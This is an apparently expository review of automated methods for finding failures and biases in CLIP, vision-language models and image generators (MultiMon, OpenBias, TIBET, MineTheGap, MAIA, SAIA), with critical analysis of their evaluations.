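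The control doesn't show that GPT-4 was unaware of the 12. Its prompt refers to "an embedding model" without mentioning CLIP, and a direct question about CLIP's known weaknesses might have produced a longer list. The full system also pooled answers from six runs, while the paper doesn't mention repeating the control.

It also doesn't show that the failures were new to researchers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that CLIP largely ignores word order and that BERT, an older language model, struggles with negation. It is useful that MultiMon found these failures without anyone specifying them in advance, but an engineer who had read the literature would have tested for them anyway.

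### Negation, number and space

Later research supports several of MultiMon's descriptions and suggests what causes the failures. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the negation failure partly to CLIP's training captions, which rarely mention what a picture doesn't show. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP gets negated descriptions right in almost exactly the cases where it gets the plain ones wrong, as one would expect if the word "not" had no effect.

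The same paper connects the models' errors in counting and position to how people write captions. People give exact numbers for small groups but write "several" or "group of" for larger ones, and the models count small numbers better. People also prefer "next to" to "left of", which depends on the viewpoint, and the models do worse on left and right than on "on" and "under".

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of the information in a sentence's words survives in the text encoder's output. CLIP kept 98% of the signal for colour but only 52% for spatial relations, and a wider encoder kept no more of the signal for spatial relations. This fits MultiMon's results, in which the success rate at generating failures was much lower for attributes than for spatial relations.

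CLIP's image vectors can contain spatial information that comparing them with captions doesn't reveal. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested whether ten CLIP-type encoders could match a caption about left or right to the correct image, given a photograph and its mirror image. After subtracting each encoder's general bias toward unflipped photographs, they found accuracy of 47–51%, no better than chance. But a simple classifier trained on the part of the image vector that changes under mirroring told left from right 77–99% of the time.

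The researchers then searched a million captions for wording that would work and found none for nine of the ten encoders. Even a trained classifier could not recover the relation from the image vectors of cluttered photographs. A CLIP verifier is therefore a poor way to check a failure description such as "the cup is to the left of the plate".

### From CLIP to the image generators

A generator could in principle produce different images from two vectors that differ only slightly, so Tong and colleagues also checked the images. They took 100 new pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that gave GPT-4 random caption pairs instead of suspicious ones. For each pair, one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney 5.1) produced images from both prompts. Two of the researchers, who did not know which system a pair came from, saw each image beside both prompts and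 judged whether it matched the first, the second or neither.

They counted a pair as a failure if they matched at least one of its images to the wrong prompt or to neither. By this measure, the generators failed on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's.

The test somewhat favours MultiMon because its prompts are closer in meaning. An annotator can easily distinguish a woman painting a landscape from a landscape painting on a wall, which was one of the baseline's pairs, but will find it harder to decide whether a face is "slightly annoyed" or "furious". If two prompts describe the same scene, the annotator can only guess. About 9% of pairs are like this, too few for guessing to explain most of the 60-point gap. The baseline is also a second control for the scraped pairs, since GPT-4 produced far fewer damaging prompts without them as examples.

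It is less certain that CLIP causes the generators' failures. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper and tried them on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder instead of CLIP, and on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. Each model failed about 70% of the time. The prompts were published examples of failure, so that rate overstates how often such prompts fail, but it shows that replacing CLIP doesn't remove the problem. The researchers suspect that the encoders' training data have similar gaps.

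They also ran MultiMon directly on T5 and found eight failures, with an average success rate of 77.3%. The paper describes confusion about time as unique to T5, but its own list of CLIP's failures also includes it.

Negation is still a problem in newer generators. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven configurations in *NegT2IBench*, and nine did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on those with one positive statement. Average accuracy fell most for colour, from 85.0% on prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3% on prompts such as "a non-red cup". Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to handle negation raised its overall score only from 14.5% to 14.9%, though the two runs also differed in another setting. This small gain doesn't rule out CLIP as a cause, because Tong and colleagues had predicted that repairing the encoder would not be enough and that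 most generators would need retraining to use the new vectors.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a follow-up by MultiMon's first author, applies the idea of erroneous agreement to images. It finds pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, a model trained only on images, encodes differently. The researchers wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. All the vision-language models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini got both questions in a pair right less often than random guessing would. Models built on CLIP's image encoder tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP.

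Systems that use CLIP's image encoder don't necessarily inherit all of CLIP's failures. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested left and right on carefully matched photographs. CLIP scored 49.0%, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 96.6% with the same unchanged image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses separate vectors for hundreds of image patches, whereas CLIP compares captions with a single summary vector. Looking for erroneous agreement between summary vectors is an easy way to find candidate failures, but each one needs testing in the complete system.

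### Training a model to ask difficult questions

MultiMon's proposer receives one batch of evidence and gets no feedback on whether its descriptions succeed. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead use reinforcement learning to train a questioner on the subject model's answers. The questioner receives a photograph and writes questions about it, which the subject model answers. A larger vision-language model, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and the answer correct.

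The reward for a question is:

R = a(d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − b(1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are fixed weights. The questioner is therefore rewarded only for valid questions that the subject model gets wrong, and penalized for invalid ones. The other two terms reward variety. The first, d₁, is 1 minus the question's highest cosine similarity to any earlier question about the same image that the subject model got wrong. The second, d₂, is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words.

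Without the variety terms, the subject model failed on 66.7% of valid questions, compared with 47.6% under the full reward. But the questioner repeated a few templates, such as "How many…", so most of the failures it found came from the same weakness.

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 COCO photographs, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and subject model. The table compares the trained questioner with three alternatives. ConMe, an earlier prompting method, writes follow-up questions based on the subject model's first answers. Expert iteration repeatedly fine-tunes the questioner on its successful questions.

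| Questioner | Valid questions | Failures among valid questions | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 103 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |

The researchers scored the results with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training. Crowdworkers agreed with it on 80% of judgements about validity and 75% of judgements about whether the subject model had failed. The second figure is modest, because two judges who each randomly marked half the answers as wrong would agree 50% of the time. If Gemini makes more mistakes on complicated questions, those mistakes could distort the eight-point lead over ConMe, although the paper reports that the human study confirmed the gain. MultiMon's scraping step avoids this problem because it doesn't require a judgement about the right output.

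The "skills" are labels that language models assigned to the questions afterwards. The untrained questioner, which had no feedback, covered 109 of them, so training mostly added depth within those skills rather than new ones. Eleven skills appeared only with reinforcement learning, including detecting damage and working out how connectors fit together. The average failure rate on these was about 50%, barely above the trained questioner's overall rate. The paper also lists six skills that only the other methods tested, but one of them, recognising user interfaces, appears in a later table with a 56.6% failure rate for the trained questioner.

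Failure rates for recognising signs and logos stayed near 50% or higher for subject models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For detecting fine differences, the rate fell from 58.2% on the smallest model to 12.2% on the largest. As with VisionPsy-Nano, the questions target weak spots, so these are not normal error rates.

A label such as "sign recognition" is also less precise than most of MultiMon's descriptions, because it names the ability a question requires but not which signs the model misreads or under what conditions. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the subject model failed on new questions written from the labels alone. That kind of test exposed MultiMon's mistake about homonyms.

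## Finding unlisted biases in image generators: OpenBias and MineTheGap

The failures MultiMon finds are visible in a single picture, because the picture contradicts its prompt. A generator that responds to "a photo of a doctor" with a man in a white coat has followed the prompt, and you can only see that it hardly ever draws a woman by looking at a batch of pictures. Researchers have often counted genders and skin tones in such batches, but they had to know in advance what to count. Newer systems use a language model to suggest what to count.

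### OpenBias

*OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of ordinary image captions. A language model, the proposer, reads each caption and suggests a possible bias, a list of classes and a question. For a caption about a train, it might suggest "train colour", a list of colours and "What colour is the train?" The system drops any suggestion whose question the caption already answers, for example by mentioning a red train. The generator then draws several images for each caption, and a VQA model, the verifier, assigns each image to one of the classes.

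The severity score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

severity = 1 + Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

Here p(c) is the share of images in class c, and K is the number of classes. The score is 0 if all classes are equally common and 1 if every image falls into the same class. With two classes, an 80/20 split scores only 0.28, while a set of 14 images of men and one of a woman scores 0.65.

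The score also depends on which classes the language model lists. Suppose half the trains are red and half are blue. The severity is 0 if the list contains only those two colours, but 0.67 for the same images if it contains eight.

OpenBias can score each caption separately and average the results, or pool the images from all captions. Pooling can hide a bias. For example, if a generator draws only women in kitchens and only men in garages, the pooled images may look balanced.

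D'Incà and colleagues compared OpenBias's scores with people's judgements of the same images. The severity scores differed by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people agreed with OpenBias about which class the generator favoured 67% of the time. That is low agreement for a judgement as simple as whether a set of images shows mostly men.

The researchers also compared the VQA model's answers with those of FairFace, a classifier trained to recognise gender, age and race, and found that the two largely agreed. This supports OpenBias's results for those three attributes, which older methods could already measure, but provides little evidence about the new ones, which in tests of Stable Diffusion included train colour, laptop brand and horse breed. The same group's follow-up, *GradBias* (2024), adds a step that examines how individual words in a prompt influence a bias.

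### TIBET: one prompt at a time

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) audits a single prompt chosen by the user. GPT-3 lists ways that images for that prompt might be biased, then writes altered prompts for each. For "a philosopher", the cultural alternatives include a Native American philosopher. The generator produces 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each alternative. A VQA model describes the images, and the system counts how often each concept appears.

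The similarity between two sets of images is the overlap of their counts:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are the counts of the same concept in the two sets. If "man" appears 40 times in one set and 30 times in the other, it adds 30 to the numerator and 40 to the denominator. TIBET reports a strong bias when the original images resemble one alternative much more than the others, and little bias when they resemble all of them about equally. For the prompt "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly drew Greek philosophers, and culture was among the strongest biases, along with gender and facial expression.

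Chinchure and colleagues tested GPT-3's suggestions on 100 prompts. They showed crowdworkers ten possible biases for each prompt, some from GPT-3 and the rest chosen at random, and asked which might apply. The workers accepted 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of all the biases they accepted, and 87% of the common social ones, such as gender and age. GPT-3's true coverage may be lower, since biases left out of the ten options could not be counted as missed.

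TIBET's bias scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of social biases in the images. When CLIP replaced the VQA model for comparing images, the correlation was only 0.07. The VQA model was wrong about 18% of the time, and simulating errors at that rate changed the bias scores by 13%. But the simulated errors were random, and a model that consistently mistakes one group for another would distort the scores more.

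### MineTheGap: searching for the prompts too

OpenBias and TIBET audit only the prompts they are given. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn et al., 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that produce biased images. In each round, the algorithm keeps the best prompts and varies them to make the next round's candidates.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, writes 15 prompts of up to eight words. The generator draws 15 images for each, and the system keeps the five prompts with the highest bias scores. Llama writes two variants of each, such as changing a doctor to a dentist in a clinic, and adds five new prompts to keep the search from getting stuck. A run of 25 rounds requires 5,625 images.

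To score a prompt, Llama also writes 15 variations that keep its meaning but fill in details it left open. For "a photo of a doctor", these include "a photo of a female doctor" and a doctor in a busy emergency room. CLIP then measures the similarity S between every variation i and every image j:

bias score = ½ (Q{maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ} + Q{maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ}) / mean(S)

The first term takes the best-matching image for each variation and is low when the images leave out things the variations mention. The second takes the best-matching variation for each image and is low when the images show things no variation mentions, such as the masks that the generator FLUX.1 Schnell often puts on nurses. Q takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so a few poor matches don't determine the result. Dividing by the average similarity makes scores comparable across subjects.

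A lower score means more bias. The most biased prompts scored about 1.02, meaning the weaker of the best matches were only about 2% above the average similarity.

The variations with the worst matches serve as failure descriptions. In one test, FLUX drew no female doctors, and the system listed "female doctor" among the missing concepts. It also found that FLUX always put a playing dog on grass and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew violets in close-up. Most of the missing concepts concerned settings. When the researchers told Llama to vary gender, race and age, the search found prompts for which FLUX drew only male scientists and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light hair.

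To check the results, Cohen and colleagues showed participants the images for a prompt from the search beside those for a random prompt, and asked which set looked less biased in ways the prompt didn't specify. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the majority did not choose the prompt from the search. The difference in score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of votes. This may slightly overstate the agreement, because the setting used for Q gave the highest correlation of those the researchers tried.

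### The check against US jobs

Cohen and colleagues also tested the score on portraits of people in 40 occupations, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ranked the occupations by bias score, using variations that combined genders and races, and compared this ranking with one based on how uneven each occupation's gender split is in US employment statistics. Air conditioning installers, 98.5% of whom are men, came first in both rankings.

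| Method | Rank correlation with US statistics |
|---|---|
| MineTheGap with CLIP | 0.72 |
| Stable Bias, an earlier method | 0.68 |
| OpenBias, using a VQA model to identify gender | 0.64 |
| MineTheGap with SigLIP | 0.63 |
| MineTheGap with SigLIP 2 | 0.62 |

MineTheGap's lead is small for a test with 40 occupations, and it disappears when CLIP is replaced with either of the other two image-text models. The researchers chose CLIP because it did best on this test.

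The test is also indirect, because it compares the scores with US workforce data rather than with counts of the men and women in the images. If a generator drew equal numbers of male and female electricians, an accurate score would indicate little bias for electricians, but this would lower the correlation with the workforce data. The test therefore works only to the extent that Stable Diffusion reproduces the gender imbalances of the US workforce.

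### Where the two systems disagree

Cohen and colleagues ran OpenBias on prompts that their own score had marked as biased and published several for which OpenBias found no bias.

| Prompt | What OpenBias considered | What MineTheGap's variations added |
|---|---|---|
| A person holding a hot dog with onions | The person's gender, age and activity | A child, different locations |
| A person wearing purple and black striped socks | Sock colour | Holding a coffee cup, standing on a mountain trail |
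| A young boy with face paint | Paint colour, the child's gender and age | Tiger stripes, a matching hat and cloak |
| A hedgehog in a rattan basket | Type of animal, basket material | A rustic cabin, a stone wall with ivy |
| A lioness walking in tall grass | The animal, its colour, the height of the grass | "Strolling", "a sea of tall grass" |

In the first two cases, OpenBias generated the wrong questions because its language model is never given the images. The hot dog pictures contained no visible person, so questions about the person's gender had no answer. The sock pictures showed only the socks, but OpenBias generated a question about whether they were purple or black. MineTheGap's variations revealed the problem because they described the rest of the person. One could also call this a failure to follow the prompt, which specified a person.

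For the face paint prompt, OpenBias found no bias because the colours were almost evenly mixed, though the designs were all similar. For the hedgehog prompt, it discarded both candidate biases because the prompt already specified the animal and the basket, which left nothing to measure.

The lioness is a weaker example for MineTheGap because the published variations are nearly paraphrases of the prompt, so they don't show what else the generator could have drawn. If all the variations mean the same thing and the images are alike, every similarity is about the same. The best matches are then close to the average, and the score falls to about 1, which counts as heavily biased. A low score can therefore mean either that the images lack variety the prompt allows or that the language model failed to suggest any. Because the search selects for low scores, it may favour prompts for which Llama wrote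 variations that were too similar. People also found the images repetitive in the human comparisons, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

All these examples come from MineTheGap's developers, who did not publish cases in which only OpenBias found a bias. Such cases should exist, because OpenBias measures proportions, while MineTheGap mostly measures whether something appears. If a generator draws 14 male doctors and one female doctor, OpenBias gives the gender bias a severity of 0.65, but the one woman is enough for MineTheGap to match "a female doctor". In the MineTheGap paper's comparison, three generators each drew at least one female doctor, and MineTheGap listed other missing concepts for them, such as a doctor examining a patient.

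### Planted biases

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested OpenBias on 17 image generators that they had trained to add an unrequested feature when certain words appeared together in a prompt. For example, one drew a bald man whenever the prompt contained both "president" and "writing". An attacker could use the same method to insert a brand's T-shirt into people's pictures.

AutoDebias shows a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to ten of the generated images and prompts it to identify features that appear unusually often. With ten images, it detected 91.6% of the planted biases on average, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. These averages cover different categories, because OpenBias has results only for general biases (46.6%) and headwear (15.6%), not for hairstyles, facial features or accessories. On the two shared categories, AutoDebias averaged 97.5%, an even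 larger lead.

OpenBias does badly on these faults for the same reason as on the socks. Its language model proposes biases from the text alone, and it is unlikely to suggest baldness after reading "a president writing". A model shown ten images of bald presidents would almost certainly notice the pattern.

The high detection rate still warrants some caution because human annotators had selected images that contained the planted bias, and the system examined several batches and kept the strongest result. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for clean generators, which an engineer would need before using the system on a generator that may have no planted bias.

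### Prompts that reveal hidden biases

A biased generator can also pass a test that uses the wrong prompts. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, look for neutral-sounding prompts that produce images of people of mostly one gender or race. Unlike OpenBias, their method starts from a known bias and searches for the wording that triggers it.

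The language model Mistral 7B writes the prompt a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, small classifiers read the image generator's internal activations and estimate how likely the image is to show, for example, a man. The search maximises:

log P(s) + λ log P(man | s)

P(s) is the probability that the language model would write the prompt s. Including it keeps the prompts natural, whereas an older method without it produced prompts such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". The second probability is an average over several generated images, and λ sets how strongly the search favors the bias.

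The table shows the percentage of images classified as male for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for two versions that other researchers modified to reduce bias. The search results are for the stronger of two λ settings.

| Source of prompts | Original | Retrained | Corrected during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
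| Guided search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The original model looks fair on the human-written prompts, which produce 53% men. Plitsis and colleagues explain that those prompts cover occupations stereotyped in both directions, so the biases cancel out. The retrained version is more balanced on prompts of that kind, but other prompts still produce about three-quarters men. Most of this bias can be found without the search, since telling a language model to write prompts that favour men got 73% men. The search made a much larger difference for the version corrected during generation. When the search was aimed at prompts that favour women, it reached 66% women on the original model but only 42% on the retrained one, so it found no bias towards women there.

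Adding a few words to a prompt can greatly change the gender balance of the images. Images of an artist were 58% male, but 79% male with "focusing intently" and 84% female with "ethereally beautiful". Some other prompts were not neutral, even though the researchers had used a language model to filter out those that gave away the gender. One prompt for a female engineer mentions a red dress. Another, for a female doctor, refers to "her patient's well-being", so a generator that draws a woman is following the prompt correctly.

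### Skewed compared with what?

Bias in a set of images is measured against a reference, the mix that the generator should have produced. OpenBias uses an even split between classes. Cai and colleagues define bias as the difference between how often a feature appears and how often it appears in the "desired" distribution. This definition is easy to apply to a planted fault, such as one that makes presidents bald, because users didn't ask for that feature. For most other features, someone has to decide what the desired distribution is.

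The choice of standard can change whether a set of images counts as biased. In the employment statistics that Cohen and colleagues used, 98.3% of US electricians are men. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would draw 15 men in a row about 77% of the time, and OpenBias would give each of those sets the maximum severity of 1. For butchers, 80.6% of whom are men, the same generator would draw 15 men in a row only about 4% of the time. An all-male set of butchers is therefore suspicious by either standard, but an all-male set of electricians is a fault only if the user wants more variety than the workforce has.

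That variety may well suit recruitment posters but may not suit illustrations for a report on the current workforce. An even split makes little sense for horse breeds, since few users want rare breeds to appear as often as common ones. Chinchure and colleagues separate social biases, such as drawing programmers as men, from incidental correlations, such as giving them glasses. Incidental correlations can make images repetitive without harming anyone, but the scores don't distinguish them from social biases.

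MineTheGap avoids the even split by using a language model to generate possibilities that people might reasonably expect. This works for details such as camera angle or scenery, for which no statistics exist. Cohen and colleagues point out that the language model may be biased too. If it omits a possibility, the audit can't flag that possibility as missing.

Their examples show this. The 15 published variations for "a photo of a doctor" include a man and a woman but don't mention race or age, so they give an audit no reason to flag a generator that draws only young white doctors. The opposite error also occurs. One variation of "a landmark in daylight" is a futuristic cityscape in artificial light, which contradicts the prompt, so an audit shouldn't penalize a generator for leaving it out. Experiments by Plitsis and colleagues also suggest a social bias. On the retrained generator, prompts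 from the language model produced 48% white people, compared with 28% for the human-written prompts.

Cohen and colleagues reply that they tell the language model to cover as many interpretations as possible, and that users can ask it to vary race or age. Such requests help with biases the user already suspects, but the method is also supposed to find biases the user doesn't suspect. They also found that Llama, Qwen and LLaDA led the search to similar prompts, though models trained on similar text may miss the same interpretations. The human comparisons are better evidence because the participants never saw the variations. In these comparisons, the score often matched people's judgments of which images were repetitive, but the comparisons can't reveal what both the language model and the participants failed to consider.

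The language model has to mention each possibility only once for the list of missing concepts, but the score depends on how often each one appears. Since the score uses the fourth-lowest match, a single missing variation barely changes it. If only one of the 15 variations mentions a woman, a generator that never draws women can still get a good score, and the search may pass over the prompt.

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) argues that people should decide what counts as a bias. Its tool lets users look through generated images, type in a feature they suspect is unevenly distributed, and see how well CLIP matches it to each group. Four experts used it to examine images from Stable Diffusion 3 and listed 24 features, two of which turned out to be balanced. TIBET's automatically generated bias categories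 covered only 12 of the 24. The features it missed included bare skin, which appeared more often in pictures of women, and black-and-white photography, which was more common for men.

People who use such a tool still depend on the auditing model to measure the biases they suspect. When one user searched for "a black person", CLIP's best match was a dark silhouette. Eschner and colleagues also ran their measure on real photographs with equal numbers of men in the Latino and white groups, and CLIP still associated "male" slightly more with the white group. The same check would work for the automatic systems, since any bias they report in a balanced set of photographs must come from the auditing model.

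## Agents that design their own experiments: MAIA and SAIA

In most of the systems described so far, researchers decided in advance how to test a failure description. Bias-to-Text always compares misclassified images with correctly classified ones, and OpenBias always asks the same questions about a new batch of images. An agent is a language model or vision-language model that runs programs and uses each result to choose its next step. If an audit of the waterbird classifier turned up the word "forest", an agent could swap the background of an image to see whether the forest causes the error, then repeat the test with a bamboo background or with a duck as the bird. But the agent can make poor decisions about how many images to test and when to stop.

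### MAIA

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which they believe was the first agent of this kind for image models. It consists of GPT-4V and a library of Python functions. One function returns the subject model's response to an image, which may be its score for a class or the activity of a single neuron (a unit inside the network). The others let MAIA:

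- find the 15 ImageNet validation images that produce the strongest response
- generate images from a written prompt, using Stable Diffusion 1.5
- edit an image by written instruction, using a model called InstructPix2Pix
- get a description of some images from a second copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't have MAIA's hypothesis and so can't read it into the pictures

MAIA writes a hypothesis and a short program to test it. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the images and numbers. MAIA then revises the hypothesis and writes another program, repeating the process until it outputs a final description.

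Most of the paper's tests concern single neurons. The researchers built 85 artificial neurons that respond to known things, such as stripes or a dog on a leash. They then showed crowdworkers what each neuron responds to, along with two competing descriptions of it. The workers preferred MAIA's description to one from MILAN, an older system that runs no experiments, in 73% of trials. They preferred MAIA's description to one from a human expert with the same tools in 53% of trials, so MAIA did about as well as the experts.

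### Removing a spurious feature

The test closest to an audit used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appears with one kind of background, and in the test images the pairings change. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on Spawrious and picked the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its final layer. They ran MAIA on each of the 50 to decide whether the neuron responded to one breed in any setting or depended on something else, and MAIA kept 22. The researchers then fitted a new final layer to those 22 neurons, using only data with the misleading backgrounds.

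| Neurons used | Data for the new layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original classifier) | Misleading | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | Misleading | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | Misleading | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a statistical method | Misleading | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Misleading | 83.7% |
| 147 chosen by the statistical method | Balanced | 83.0% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method | Balanced | 86.5% |

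The random choice of neurons is the kind of control that LADDER lacked. It shows that using fewer neurons doesn't help by itself, so MAIA's judgements about individual neurons must have been mostly sound.

It is less clear that the task needed an agent. The prompt defined a spurious neuron as one that responds to a breed only in certain contexts, and it listed the five settings in the data (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow), though it didn't name the spurious feature. MAIA often responded by testing all four breeds in different settings. A fixed script could generate each breed in each setting and make the same comparison, but the paper doesn't include one as a control. MAIA's image generator is also closely related to the one that made the dataset, so its test images probably suited this classifier unusually well.

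MAIA also searched for biases in an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152. Its prompt asked it to find settings in which the classifier's score for a class fell even though the object was still present. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this search exploratory and acknowledge that it found only broad categories of failure. For some classes, such as flagpole, MAIA reported no preference, but the researchers warn that failing to find a bias doesn't show that there is none.

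### How MAIA goes wrong

Many of MAIA's mistakes come from its tools. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object. MAIA may then draw a conclusion from a picture that doesn't show what it asked for. The researchers reduced the problem by telling MAIA to request "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" rather than "remove the bowtie". Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved the descriptions of neurons in two of three networks but made little difference for the third.

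MAIA also shows confirmation bias. In one case, it generated a single underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs had, then stopped experimenting and gave a far too specific description. The prompts may be partly responsible, since those for the dog and ImageNet tasks instruct MAIA to revise its hypotheses only when a new image produces a higher response than earlier ones. This is poor advice because a low response often refutes a hypothesis that predicted a high one.

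### SAIA: predicting the next images

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA to address this weakness. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent and has much the same tools as MAIA, but its prompt omits the instruction about higher responses. Its main addition is a test that each conclusion must pass before the agent may stop.

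SAIA takes a subject model and a target concept, such as "suit", and looks for attributes that raise or lower the model's score when a suit is present. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model uses it to write 20 image prompts that all include a suit. Ten also include the attribute and should score high, and the other ten leave it out and should score low. A text-to-image model generates the images, and the subject model scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, it receives the 20 images with their scores, along with ten real photographs that scored highly, and starts again with new hypotheses.

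Li and colleagues limit this to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one whose predictions fitted best. A round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and ten rounds cost about $3.

The researchers' poster follows a run on a suit detector with a planted preference for suits worn by men:

1. SAIA retrieved the highest-scoring photographs, whose scores were around 0.8.
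2. It tested whether the detector preferred black suits, then whether it preferred corporate settings, and settled on corporate settings.
3. The 20 new images contradicted this. Some suits in offices scored low, and some suits elsewhere scored high.
4. SAIA went back to testing. It tried suits seen from a 45-degree angle, then compared men with women, and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit.
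5. In the next set of images, the published scores were 0.65 to 0.75 for men and 0.17 to 0.27 for women, so the run ended.

An agent without the check would have reported corporate settings, because pictures of people in suits at the office mostly show men. The image generator makes this imbalance worse. Li and colleagues found that it almost always draws a man for "a person wearing a tie".

### A benchmark of 130 planted faults

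To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 subject models with known faults. Each one joins two existing models. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for the target object and gives it a score O(x). A second model then checks for the attribute. This is usually SigLIP, guided by a phrase such as "a red bus", but FairFace does the job for gender and age. The final score for an image x is:

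- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if the object is absent
- O(x), if the object and the attribute are both present
- (1 − α) · O(x), if the object is present without the attribute

The constant α sets the strength of the fault. Take a bird detector that relies on beaches, and a bird that Grounding DINO scores at 0.8. On a beach the bird keeps its 0.8. In a forest it gets 0.4 when α is 0.5 and only 0.08 when α is 0.9. (The paper's own text is inconsistent about α, and this version of the formula comes from the poster.)

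The 18 kinds of fault are five colours, two materials, six settings, one group for the object's state (such as a vase with flowers in it), two genders and two age groups. Thirty of the listed models have a stereotyped link to gender or age, such as an apron detector that prefers women, and another thirty have the reverse link. The reversed models test whether the agent reports what it measured or what it expected.

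### With and without self-reflection

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first describes the highest-scoring images without running experiments, as MILAN does. The second is a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model but no check on its conclusion. The third runs ten such agents and keeps the best answer.

They scored every description by its predictiveness, which is the share of 20 new images that score as the description predicts. As in SAIA's own check, ten of the images should score high and ten should score low. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds and ended above all three alternatives, at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It came close to the score of the true description, which is the most that could be expected of any method.

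Some of that rise is expected, because SAIA keeps revising its conclusion until it does well on a test like the one used to measure the rise. The most informative comparison is therefore with the ten-agent alternative. Like SAIA, it makes many attempts and keeps the answer with the highest predictiveness, but its agents get no feedback on why an attempt failed. SAIA does better, which suggests that the feedback helps, not just the number of attempts.

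*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) shows what can happen without that control. Its agent applies a similar loop to features inside language models. A revised description ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model revised it. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time.

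Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. It read the true description of each fault and chose which of two candidate descriptions was closer in meaning. With α at 0.9, it preferred SAIA's description to those of the three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons. The judge had to choose even when both were right or both wrong, which pulls the figure towards 50%. If such ties split evenly, 60% means SAIA's description was better 20 percentage points more often than it was worse. This gain is real but smaller than "outperforms" might suggest, and the comparison does not measure how often SAIA's description was correct.

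The prompt also makes the benchmark easier. It suggests looking for effects of setting, gender and age, and its two examples of finished answers describe preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. White objects and beach settings are among the 18 kinds of fault. This can't explain SAIA's lead if the other agents had the same prompt, but SAIA might do worse on a fault that its prompt doesn't hint at.

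SAIA's descriptions were less predictive on the reversed models than on the stereotyped ones, although they still improved from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to biases in Claude and the image generator. To test the generator's effect, they used a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the fault every time but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. If every picture showed a man, SAIA could not discover that gender matters, because it would have no pictures of women for comparison.

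In another test, they replaced half of the image prompts with empty ones, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these trials and usually ignored the bad images or switched to editing a real photograph. But an unrelated picture is about the easiest tool failure to detect, and a subtler error, such as the right suit on the wrong sort of person, is more dangerous to the audit.

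### When two attributes matter

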